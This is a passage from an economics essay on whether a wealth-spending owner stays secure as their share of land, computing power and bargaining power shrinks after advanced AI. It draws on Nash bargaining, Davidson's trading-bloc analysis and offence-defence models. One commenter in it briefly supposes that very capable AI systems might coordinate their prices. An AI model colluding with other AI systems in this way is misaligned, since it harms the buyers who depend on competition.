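In a reply to the essay, Trammell wrote that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors have given them other things to buy. The same could happen with land. If new products take up a growing share of everyone's budget, rents will rise more slowly than wealth, and the tenant's losses and the landlord's gains will both be smaller than in the example.

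### Making more room

Builders can fit more homes on the same land, which helps for a surprisingly long time. The world's land, including deserts and ice, comes to about 1.8 hectares per person. Suppose someone starts with an average fortune and consumes like the consuming owner, while everyone else reinvests, and all of them spend the same fraction of their wealth on land. After fifty years, this person can rent about 670 square metres, enough for a house and garden. After a hundred years, they can rent about 25 square metres, the size of a large room, but in a twenty-storey building that much ground provides 500 square metres of floor.

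Building higher can't make up for a falling share indefinitely. In this example, each doubling in the number of storeys offsets only about ten and a half years of decline. Reclaiming land from the sea has a similar effect, as does faster transport, which lets people live comfortably on land that used to be too remote. Someone content with a virtual beach may need hardly any land, although the computers that run it need some.

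None of this creates more land beside a particular harbour or on the street where someone grew up. Faster transport can even make the best sites more expensive, because more people can reach them. A consuming owner can probably afford a pleasant place to live for a long time, since there are many substitutes, but would do better to buy early if they want a particular place.

### Comfort and control

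Land gives its owner power over other people when they need that particular piece and have no good alternative, so the amount of land someone owns is a poor guide to their power. A landlord with one of a thousand similar flats can't demand much, because an unhappy tenant can move, but the owner of a district's only well can demand a great deal.

A 2026 Fair Observer commentary describes sites of this kind in the AI industry. Data centres need land with building permission close to power lines, and its supply is fixed until someone extends the grid, which can take a decade. In the arid American West, other users already hold most of the water rights. Developers with unlimited money may still have to wait. An owner who consumes but has one suitable site could matter more to them than someone with a hundred plots of pasture, at least until the government built another power line or forced a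 sale.

Owning land also protects people from other people's power. Before the secret ballot, British landlords could punish tenants for how they voted. A consuming owner who owns a home outright has no landlord to fear. This security is close to a threshold good, since one modest home provides it and richer neighbours don't reduce it. The owner can still lose the home to taxes or compulsory purchase.

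Control also depends on the form of ownership. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish between receiving income from an asset and controlling it. Cash payments from the state give people little control, voting shares give them more, and machines that their owners can personally switch off would give them more still. They mention family farms as something people could control more tangibly than shares. An investor in a land fund receives part of the rent and gains when prices rise, but usually can't decide who lives on the land or block a power station there. A consuming owner who exchanged an estate for shares in such a fund would be just as rich, but would have given up most of their say over the land.

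## Is computing power a positional resource?

Factories can make more chips, while the supply of land beside a harbour is fixed, so having a small share of the world's computing power may harm an owner less than having a small share of its land. How much the share matters depends on what the computing is used for. A fixed task, such as diagnosing a broken wrist or running a household, takes a certain amount of computing, however much other people have. In a contest, such as trading, a lawsuit, an advertising campaign or a race to make a discovery, the result depends on how much computing rivals can use.

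### Fixed tasks

Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives this as an example of AI that people own instead of renting. The diagnosis gets no worse when somebody else builds a bigger data centre, so computing power for this purpose is a threshold good.

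The threshold also falls over time, because developers find better algorithms. If the computation needed for a task halves every year, after ten years the task needs less than a thousandth of the original chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a claim by the Chinese developer Z.AI that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), match models with two to three trillion. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

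However, people may not be content with the same tasks for long. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that costs fall sharply once a freely available model can do a job, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable jobs possible. A consuming owner who wants the best medical care of year 50 will need far more computing than one who is happy with the care of year 0, but neither gets worse care because a neighbour gets better care.

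A more serious difficulty is that ordinary chores include small contests. An AI that runs a household has to haggle with sellers' AI systems and spot fraudulent messages written by other AI systems. It needs more computing power for these tasks as those systems improve.

### A tenfold gap

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computation reduced their language models' prediction error by only about 11%. Returns like these are roughly logarithmic, so each further step in quality takes about ten times as much computation as the one before.

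Suppose two owners go to court, and one has ten times as much computing power as the other. Each uses all of it on a single AI lawyer. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in computing adds 100 points of skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The figure of 100 is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

chance of the side with less computing = 1 / (1 + 10^(100 × log₁₀(gap) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + gap^¼)

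With a tenfold gap, the weaker side wins 36% of the time. The formula on the right is the ratio form of a contest with *r* = ¼, so the result still depends on shares, but weakly. In the running example, if all other owners act as one rival and everyone turns all their wealth into computing power, the consuming owner's chance of winning falls from 37% to 20% over fifty years. At *r* = 1, it would fall from 10% to 0.41%.

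But instead of using its advantage to make one lawyer slightly better, the richer side could run ten copies of the weaker side's lawyer and submit the best of their ten briefs. If all eleven briefs are equally likely to be the best, the weaker side's chance is one in eleven, or 9%, the same as in the raffle at *r* = 1.

This works only if the richer side can tell which attempt is best. A computer can check a proof or test a program, so parallel copies are very useful in mathematics and software. It may be much harder to tell which of ten closing speeches will move a jury. If the richer side had to pick one at random, both sides would have an equal chance of winning.

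In a research race, extra computing also saves time. Suppose a discovery takes 1,000 chip-years of work. A rival with 1,000 chips finishes in one year, while an owner with 100 chips needs ten. If the rival then patents the discovery, the owner gets nothing for the work already done, like a losing bidder in an all-pay auction. The rival's advantage shrinks if extra chips can't speed up some of the work. If five of the owner's ten years were spent waiting for clinical trial results, the rival would need five and a half years and would be less than twice as fast.

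Losing such a race may even be good for the owner. If the discovery is a medicine and the rival sells it at a reasonable price, the owner can take it years before they could have developed it themselves.

### Supply, prices and ownership in 2026

Chip production can grow, but several things limited how fast in 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those chips use. New factories take years to build. Finished chips also need electricity, and the grid is slow to expand.

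Companies are spending heavily to get around these limits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI computing, projected that the largest data-centre companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Even so, chips became more expensive to rent. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites an index by the startup Liquid Compute, in which an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip cost $4.55 in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November. The price rose 58% over the year, but a fixed task would still have become about 21% cheaper if better algorithms had halved the computation it needed.

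A rise like this encourages manufacturers to build more. If chip production grows as fast as total wealth and prices stay level, a consuming owner who spends 1% of their wealth on computing every year can rent 4.4 times as much in year 50 as in year 0. In the land example, the same 1% rented four plots instead of a hundred. The owner's share of the total falls to 0.41% in both cases, but the amount they can rent falls only for land.

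Buying early helps much less with chips than with land, though, because land lasts and a chip is out of date within several years. An owner who wants to keep a tenth of the world's computing power has to keep buying a tenth of new production, which costs about a tenth of the world's total spending on chips.

Ownership is already concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, as Epoch AI found in *Who owns the world’s compute?*

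The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
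| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing hardware they use, yet OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in two years. So a company can use a great deal of computing power without owning the hardware, if owners are willing to rent it out. Some owners rent to competitors. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

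Epoch AI also points out that the leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make chips. Until then, smaller users will get a shrinking share, although the amount they get may still rise.

### Chinese labs with fewer chips

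Chinese AI developers are the closest thing to a natural test of how much a small share of computing power holds a developer back. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so Chinese owners together have at most 29%, and probably much less, because the 29% also includes every other company in the world.

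Yet Chinese labs have stayed close to the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score was 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI chips, so owning them evidently doesn't guarantee a better model, though Amazon may have chosen to use most of its chips for other things.

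Anthropic is another example. Epoch AI estimates that it had about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. A year later, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Raschka's index. Anthropic also bought more computing power during that year, so this is only weak evidence.

Other measures put open-weight models around four months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the leaders can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla finds that either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours. The gap therefore matters little to someone with a fixed task of that length, but it might matter a great deal to someone in a contest.

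Having few chips seems to limit how many copies of a model a company can run more than it limits the model's quality. *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, demand was so high that the company suspended new subscriptions within days. One would expect this if quality rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, while the number of copies rises in proportion to it. Moonshot publishes the model, so people with their own chips can run more copies, but Moonshot can't easily use those copies in a contest.

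The test has a serious flaw, because Chinese labs can learn from the leaders. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, which can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. If distillation accounts for much of Kimi's performance, a three-month lag shows how well a lab with few chips can follow a leader, but not that it could have developed those abilities first or could keep up if the leaders stopped selling access.

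Some evidence suggests that copying matters. The Business Times reports that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blames American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer. The lag may also be longer for abilities that matter in conflict. Axios reports that Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, although he runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs.

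The other flaw is that Chinese companies were using more chips than they owned. Export controls stopped them from importing the best Nvidia chips, so they rented them in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains a US rule meant to stop this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million points on an official measure of processing performance. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s across all linked data centres. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a larger scale have 90 days to get a licence.

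People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Longer gaps would increase its lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better model replaces it. If each new model also arrives 64 days behind, the lag just before the next release is about eight months with a six-month gap, and about fourteen months with a one-year gap. It would be longer still if new models arrived further behind.

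American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted chips. If Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

Money was not the main obstacle here. Data centres in Asia had been counting on renting to Chinese customers, and Ronit Jain, the head of Liquid Compute, says they are now trying to sell the excess capacity to American buyers. He links this to the recent fall in rental prices, but says prices had started falling in October, before the government published the rule. A consuming owner could be shut out in the same way because, unlike a homeowner, they would depend on others being willing to keep renting to them or selling them new chips. They would still have any models they had already downloaded, and would need only a modest number of chips to run them for fixed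 tasks.

### If output is proportional to computing

Computing power can also earn an income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. In the simplest version, where growth can't continue without more of every kind of work, long-run output is

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is all the computing power in the economy, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and *A* is a constant. The reasoning is that once chips can do all the necessary work, nothing holds growth back except the number of chips. Doubling both *Q* and *H* doubles the amount of every kind of work, and so doubles output. A worker contributes only as much as the computing they save. Since *Q* keeps growing and *H* doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners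 of computing power.

In this model, computing power isn't positional as a source of income. An owner with *q* units of computing earns *A* × *q*, whatever anyone else has, so small and large owners get the same return on each chip. If all wealth in the running example were computing power, the consuming owner's income from it would rise 4.4-fold over fifty years, while their share of the world's computing income fell from 10% to 0.41%.

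Other people's chips can even make the consuming owner richer. In a second version of the model, some of the computing power goes into research, which makes every chip more productive. The size of the gain depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With one plausible-looking value for this (Restrepo's *β* = 1), long-run productivity rises in proportion to total computing power. If that total grew 106-fold, each chip would produce 106 times as much, and the consuming owner, with 4.4 times as many chips, would produce about 465 times as much as before. Reinvesting owners would have paid for nearly all of the research. This result assumes that everyone can use the discoveries, as in the model. If the owners who made them kept them secret, the consuming owner would benefit much less.

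Restrepo's result on wages is also somewhat reassuring for an owner who has spent everything. Total wages never fall below their level before AI, because workers could in principle go back to producing things in the old way. But he notes that the argument fails if the economy also depends on other scarce resources, since people working in the old way would have to compete with the AI economy for them. If land or energy is scarce enough, food becomes positional, as in the scenario of absolute disempowerment.

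The equation also leaves out contests, because it assumes that all work adds to output. When litigants use more and more chips to beat each other, those extra chips add nothing to output. A small owner who had to join such a contest would have less left to spend on houses and holidays.

Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns broadly. If the returns were split equally and the population didn't change, each person's share would stay the same however much they spent. But people might have no say in how the chips were used.

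## How does a falling share change an owner's bargaining power?

An owner who consumes might be able to pay for something and still need somebody's consent to get it, like the Chinese AI companies trying to rent chips. For instance, the owner might want to connect a house to the power grid or buy a medicine that only one company makes. The two sides then have to bargain, and the terms depend largely on how well each could manage without the other.

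### Outside options and the surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for how two sides would divide the benefits of a deal. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if they don't agree. The surplus is what the deal adds to the two outside options combined. If an extra unit is worth the same to a side however much it already has, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

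owner's payoff = *d*₁ + ½ × (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)

Here *S* is the total with a deal, *d*₁ is the owner's outside option and *d*₂ is the other side's. Nash derived the formula from a few requirements, including that the sides waste nothing and that sides in identical positions get equal amounts.

Suppose an owner bargains with everyone else, first in a small economy and later in a larger one.

| | Small economy | Larger economy |
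|---|---|---|
| Total with a deal | 100 | 1,000 |
| Owner's outside option | 10 | 20 |
| Others' outside option | 50 | 800 |
| Surplus | 40 | 180 |
| Owner gets | 10 + 20 = 30 | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Others get | 50 + 20 = 70 | 800 + 90 = 890 |
| Owner's share | 30% | 11% |

The owner ends up with almost four times as much wealth but a much smaller share, mainly because the others need the owner less. The others' outside option rises from 50% to 80% of the total, which lowers the owner's share by 15 percentage points. The owner's outside option falls from 10% to 2%, which lowers it by another 4.

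The outside option is also a floor, because the owner can refuse any deal that gives them less. Someone who owns a farm, a power supply and the machines to run them can live without a deal, however rich everyone else becomes. How much they get above that floor depends on how much the others need them. If the others could produce 980 of the 1,000 units by themselves, a deal would create no surplus, and the owner would get only the outside option of 20.

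The market value of an owner's fortune may be a poor guide to this floor. In year 50 of the running example, the consuming owner has 43.8 units. If that wealth is in shares of other people's companies, it is worth that much only while the companies honour the shares and someone will exchange food for them. A smaller fortune in farmland and robots could provide a better outside option.

Splitting the surplus equally also assumes that both sides can wait equally well. In a standard model where the two sides take turns making offers, each side's share of the surplus is inversely proportional to its discount rate. If the owner discounts the future at 6% a year and the others at 2%, the owner gets a quarter of the surplus instead of half, and ends up with 65 units in the larger economy instead of 110. An owner who spends their returns because they are impatient could therefore also accept worse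 terms.

James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes negotiations between states as contests over who can hold out longer. In a passage quoted by Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, he says that the state that loses less without an agreement will hold out longer and is more likely to prevail. Neither state knows in advance which one that is. Fearon also argues that states bargain harder over a lasting agreement, because they will live with the terms for longer. An owner who wants a permanent guarantee of their property should therefore expect a tougher negotiation than one who wants a year's supply of electricity.

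### Trading with everyone except you

A group can also improve its outside option relative to other people's by trading only among its members. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In the running example, everyone's assets earn 10% however large the fortune, so the consuming owner falls behind only by spending. Davidson considers a world in which larger economies grow faster. If AI and robots do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and growth speeds up. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much.)

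Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year. The leader is then about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but output grows by a larger and larger factor over those 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's output 128 times the other country's.

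Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

For example, suppose a bloc produces 60 units, outsiders produce 40, and an economy's growth rate is 0.1% a year for each unit it produces. If everyone trades, the combined economy starts out growing at 10% a year, and after nine years the bloc has 600 units and the outsiders have 400. If the bloc excludes the outsiders, it needs fifteen years to reach 600, but the outsiders then have only 100. Eighteen months later, the bloc has 6,000 and the outsiders have about 118. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.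 The bloc gets rich sooner by trading, but it might accept the delay if it wants a larger share.

Saving wouldn't protect an excluded owner here. Someone with 10 units against a bloc of 90 would fall behind even if they spent nothing.

By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output. He thinks one country might also reach half alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if AI multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, the United States would have about 72%. Britain is a weak precedent, though, because its share rose only from 1% to 8%, over four centuries.

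### Can the excluded make themselves necessary?

No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised companies in many places. Davidson grants that a sudden end to trade would be expensive. But if it cut everyone's output to a third, he argues, a country with more than half of total output would still be ahead. That country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its ability to manage without trade to negotiate terms that let it keep outgrowing the others.

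The assumption that everyone suffers equally matters. If the bloc's 60 units fell to 20 while the outsiders' 40 fell only to 27, because the outsiders had the suppliers nobody could replace, the outsiders would pull ahead. A small party can have a lot of leverage this way. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with a rival instead. A commenter who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027* thought the leader could get round this by hiring away ASML's staff, buying from its suppliers or taking it over. Davidson replied that copying ASML's machines would still take many months. They agreed that ASML's position would be much weaker if the leader could stop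 rivals from catching up, because ASML would then have no other buyer to wait for.

Competition helps the weaker side more generally. Davidson imagines American AI systems directing workers in German factories. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but competition among several suppliers might leave most of the gains with the German companies. Another commenter doubted this, because very capable AI systems might coordinate their prices.

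Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. Countries behind the frontier can study the leader's products without repeating its research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop copying, but he is unsure whether it would make that effort.

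The *AI 2027* writer replied that people would still copy at human speed while the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than now. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, so they mainly disagreed about how far behind that AI would be. The best Chinese open-weight model lags by about three months. That lag is small at today's growth rates, but if output doubled every month, it would mean an eightfold difference in output.

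### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Davidson also considers whether members of a bloc would be afraid to start excluding people. Imagine a hundred people who each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but 26 of those 51 could then exclude the remaining 25. If this continued, the bloc would shrink to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and 2, so 98 of the original hundred would lose out. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

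He doubts that this fear would always be enough. Members might take the risk, share an ideology that no smaller group could use to exclude the rest, or use AI to make binding promises. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of it from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and government control the most convincing. Neither necessarily protects an owner who consumes, because people who believe in reinvesting already share a belief that excludes the owner.

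As an owner's share falls, they also become less useful as an ally. Suppose the ninety reinvesting owners in the running example divide into two camps. In year 0, the consuming owner has 10% of all wealth and can give either camp a majority of the wealth as long as each camp has at least 41 owners. By year 50, they can do so only if each camp has exactly 45. A bloc that already has a majority could still let the owner trade, but has no need to offer good terms.

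A single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. In his example, the company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first expected capital to double only about once a year right after human-level AI arrived, but he later came to see faster doubling as more plausible.

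The discussion so far leaves out the use of force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Davidson that the American economy is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate North Korea because it has nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a sufficiently large technological lead might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. For now, a country with a tiny share of world output can have an outside option that much richer countries respect.

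### Who gains more?

Political scientists spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing about whether states care about their absolute gains from cooperation or their gains relative to others'. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) defended realism, the view that states without a world government must always fear one another. It cited Kenneth Waltz's remark that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both will gain. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others will gain more and become stronger, not that they all want to get ahead. Robert Keohane, one of his opponents, thought this fear would obstruct cooperation only when states pursued positional goods such as status.

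One of Grieco's examples is Europe's attempt at monetary union in the 1970s, which broke down partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Norway became more favorable to a Nordic economic union partly because Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a development bank. When one side resists a deal because the other would gain more, the other can sometimes pay it to accept.

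With the larger economy in the Nash example, the rich side might be the one to object. Both sides gain 90 units from the deal, but the owner's share rises from 2.4% (20 of 820 units) without a deal to 11% with one. A rival determined to protect its share would turn this down. It might demand a division that keeps shares where they would be without a deal, which would give the owner about 24 units instead of 110. Davidson thinks countries would find constant shares a natural and fair-seeming basis for trade, but under them a small owner would lose most of the benefit of being needed.

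Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained why states that want only absolute wealth may still worry about relative gains. In his model, one state may later be able to use its gains to attack the other. States have to worry about relative gains when fighting would do the attacker little enough harm that force is a real threat, and can ignore them otherwise.

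A consuming owner who cares only about their own wealth may still do better to refuse a profitable deal if it strengthens a rival. Suppose the owner has 40 units and can accept a deal worth another 5, but the deal strengthens the rival enough to raise the chance that the rival later seizes everything from 5% to 20%. The owner can expect to keep 38 units (95% of 40) without the deal and 36 units (80% of 45) with it, so they should refuse. If the chance of seizure rose only to 10%, they could expect to keep 40.5 units with the deal and should accept.

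*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, emphasises a related result from a later article by Powell. Scholars had treated the desire for relative gains as a cause of states' behaviour, but it is often an effect of how secure they are. The post also criticises the popular argument that two sides who meet repeatedly will learn to cooperate because each can punish the other next time. If one side can eliminate the other in the first round, it doesn't have to fear being punished later.

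The number of owners matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. Suppose a reinvesting owner can make a trade that earns it one unit and the consuming owner two. If they are the only two owners, the trade puts the reinvesting owner one unit further behind or cuts its lead by one unit. If there are 89 other reinvesting owners, the trade also gains it one unit on each of them, and if it refuses, one of them may take the trade instead.

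Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' argument, and Snidal replied with a proof that didn't depend on those assumptions, according to the abstract of *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) predicted that fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because power would be spread among several states. American restrictions on chip sales to China fit Snidal's theory if AI has only two leading powers, although they seem to contradict Liberman's prediction. An owner who consumes is therefore safer facing ninety competing rivals than one bloc, even with the same share of wealth.

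### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer worries about exclusion with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Someone who is worse than their trading partner at making everything can still specialise in what they are least bad at, and both can gain from the trade.

For example, suppose the consuming owner's machines can make either 2 loaves or 1 brick an hour, while the others' machines can make 100 of either. The owner gives up 2 loaves to make a brick and the others give up only 1, so both sides gain if the owner buys bricks at 1.5 loaves each. In an hour, the owner can make 2 loaves and trade them for 1.33 bricks, a third more than the owner's machines could make. The others give up 1.33 loaves to make those bricks and receive 2, so they gain 0.67 loaves.

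Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange could benefit both sides if trading used no resources, but here the others' gain is less than 1% of what they produce. If their machines became a hundred times more productive at both tasks, they would still gain only 0.67 loaves, which would then be less than 0.01% of their output. Negotiating or delivering could easily use up more than that, in which case the richer side would have no reason to trade.

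The richer side may also have a reason to refuse a profitable trade. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that might later fight. Trade raises both countries' incomes, but the smaller one gains more relative to its size, as in the loaves example, and spends a larger fraction of its gain on weapons. If the countries are unequal enough, the larger one does better without trade. A higher chance of conflict tends to widen the range of sizes over which it refuses.

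Garfinkel and colleagues find similar considerations in several historical rivalries, though they don't claim that history proves their model. Between 1937 and 1940 Japan imported 90% of its petroleum, and two-thirds of those imports came from the United States. The United States tightened its sanctions on Japan in stages before entering the Second World War. Britain kept trading with Germany until the First World War began, even while preparing to fight, because both economies benefited so much.

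An owner who consumes might have one bargaining advantage. In the model, the larger country fears trade because its rival turns the proceeds into weapons. An owner who visibly spends the proceeds on houses and holidays is less threatening, so richer owners have less reason to refuse to trade with them.

Even when both sides could gain from exchange, the stronger side may do better by taking what it wants. Suppose the owner makes 2 loaves an hour on a site where the others' machines could make 20. If the law protects the owner's property, the owner's outside option is 2 loaves and the others get nothing from the site without a deal, so a deal creates a surplus of 18. Nash's formula gives the owner the outside option plus half the surplus, so the others pay a rent of 2 + 9 = 11 loaves an hour.

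Now suppose the others can seize the site by giving up the equivalent of 4 loaves an hour. Their outside option rises to 16 and the owner's falls to zero. The surplus is 4 loaves, so the rent falls from 11 loaves to 2. This happens even if nobody attacks. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise point out that arms can serve as a bargaining tool without open conflict. If the others instead had to give up 12 loaves an hour to seize the site, the rent would be 6. As long as seizure is worthwhile for them, the owner gets half of what they would have to give up.

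## Can strong defences protect an owner with a small share?

How much rivals must give up to seize an owner's property depends partly on how well the owner defends it. An owner who consumes can't stop other people from getting richer, but may be able to defend the property well enough that an attack would take more than they are willing to give up.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis wrote that attackers have the advantage when it is easier to destroy another side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Political scientists call this the offence-defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann measure it by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. The result is the defence cost ratio, or *k*. If *k* is 3, an attacker has to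 spend three times as much as the defender to take the territory.

### How small a share is safe?

Suppose an owner with share *s* of all wealth puts everything into defence, and everyone else unites and puts everything into attack. The owner is safe as long as the attackers can't afford *k* times the defence:

1 − *s* ≤ *k* × *s*, which means *s* ≥ 1 / (1 + *k*)

In the running example, the consuming owner starts with 10% of all wealth, and the ratio of the others' wealth to the owner's grows by about 6.8% a year.

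| Defence cost ratio (*k*) | Smallest safe share | How long the consuming owner is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Never |
| 10 | 9.1% | Less than 2 years |
| 100 | 0.99% | About 37 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 72 years |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | About 107 years |

Each tenfold increase in *k* keeps the owner safe for about 35 more years. Any fixed *k* therefore only delays the loss of safety. To stay safe permanently, the owner would need defences that improved by 6.8% a year relative to attack. An owner who had reinvested everything would still have a 10% share and would be safe indefinitely with a *k* of 9.

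The table shows the worst case, in which the rivals act together. If the other wealth belongs to ninety separate owners who won't cooperate, the consuming owner has to hold off only one at a time. A *k* of 3 then protects the owner for about 52 years, and a *k* of 100 for about 105.

Rivals also have to want to attack. In year 50 the owner has 43.8 units. Suppose they spend *d* units on defence, which the fighting would destroy, so that an attacker would spend *k* × *d* to win what remains. The attack doesn't pay if

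*k* × *d* ≥ 43.8 − *d*, which means *d* ≥ 43.8 / (1 + *k*)

With a *k* of 100, that is 0.43 units, or 1% of the owner's fortune. The formula doesn't include the attackers' wealth, so a small owner can stay safe from rivals who attack only for profit, however far the owner's share falls.

This kind of safety is expensive when *k* is low. With a *k* of 3, the owner must keep a quarter of their wealth in arms. If arms earn nothing, the owner's overall return drops from 10% to 7.5%, and they must cut their spending by about a third to keep their wealth growing at 3%. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and concludes that they fare worst when the balance between attack and defence is intermediate. When defence is very strong, states need few arms to keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely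 but tends to be short and cheap. In between, states need a lot of arms to deter attacks, and the wars that do happen are large. But an owner could still lose everything in a short, cheap war.

A rival may also attack to remove an opponent rather than for profit, or because it could earn much more from the owner's land than the owner does. If the attacker gets most of its weapons back afterwards, the cost of the attack is also much lower than the estimate based on *k*.

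### Lanchester's two laws

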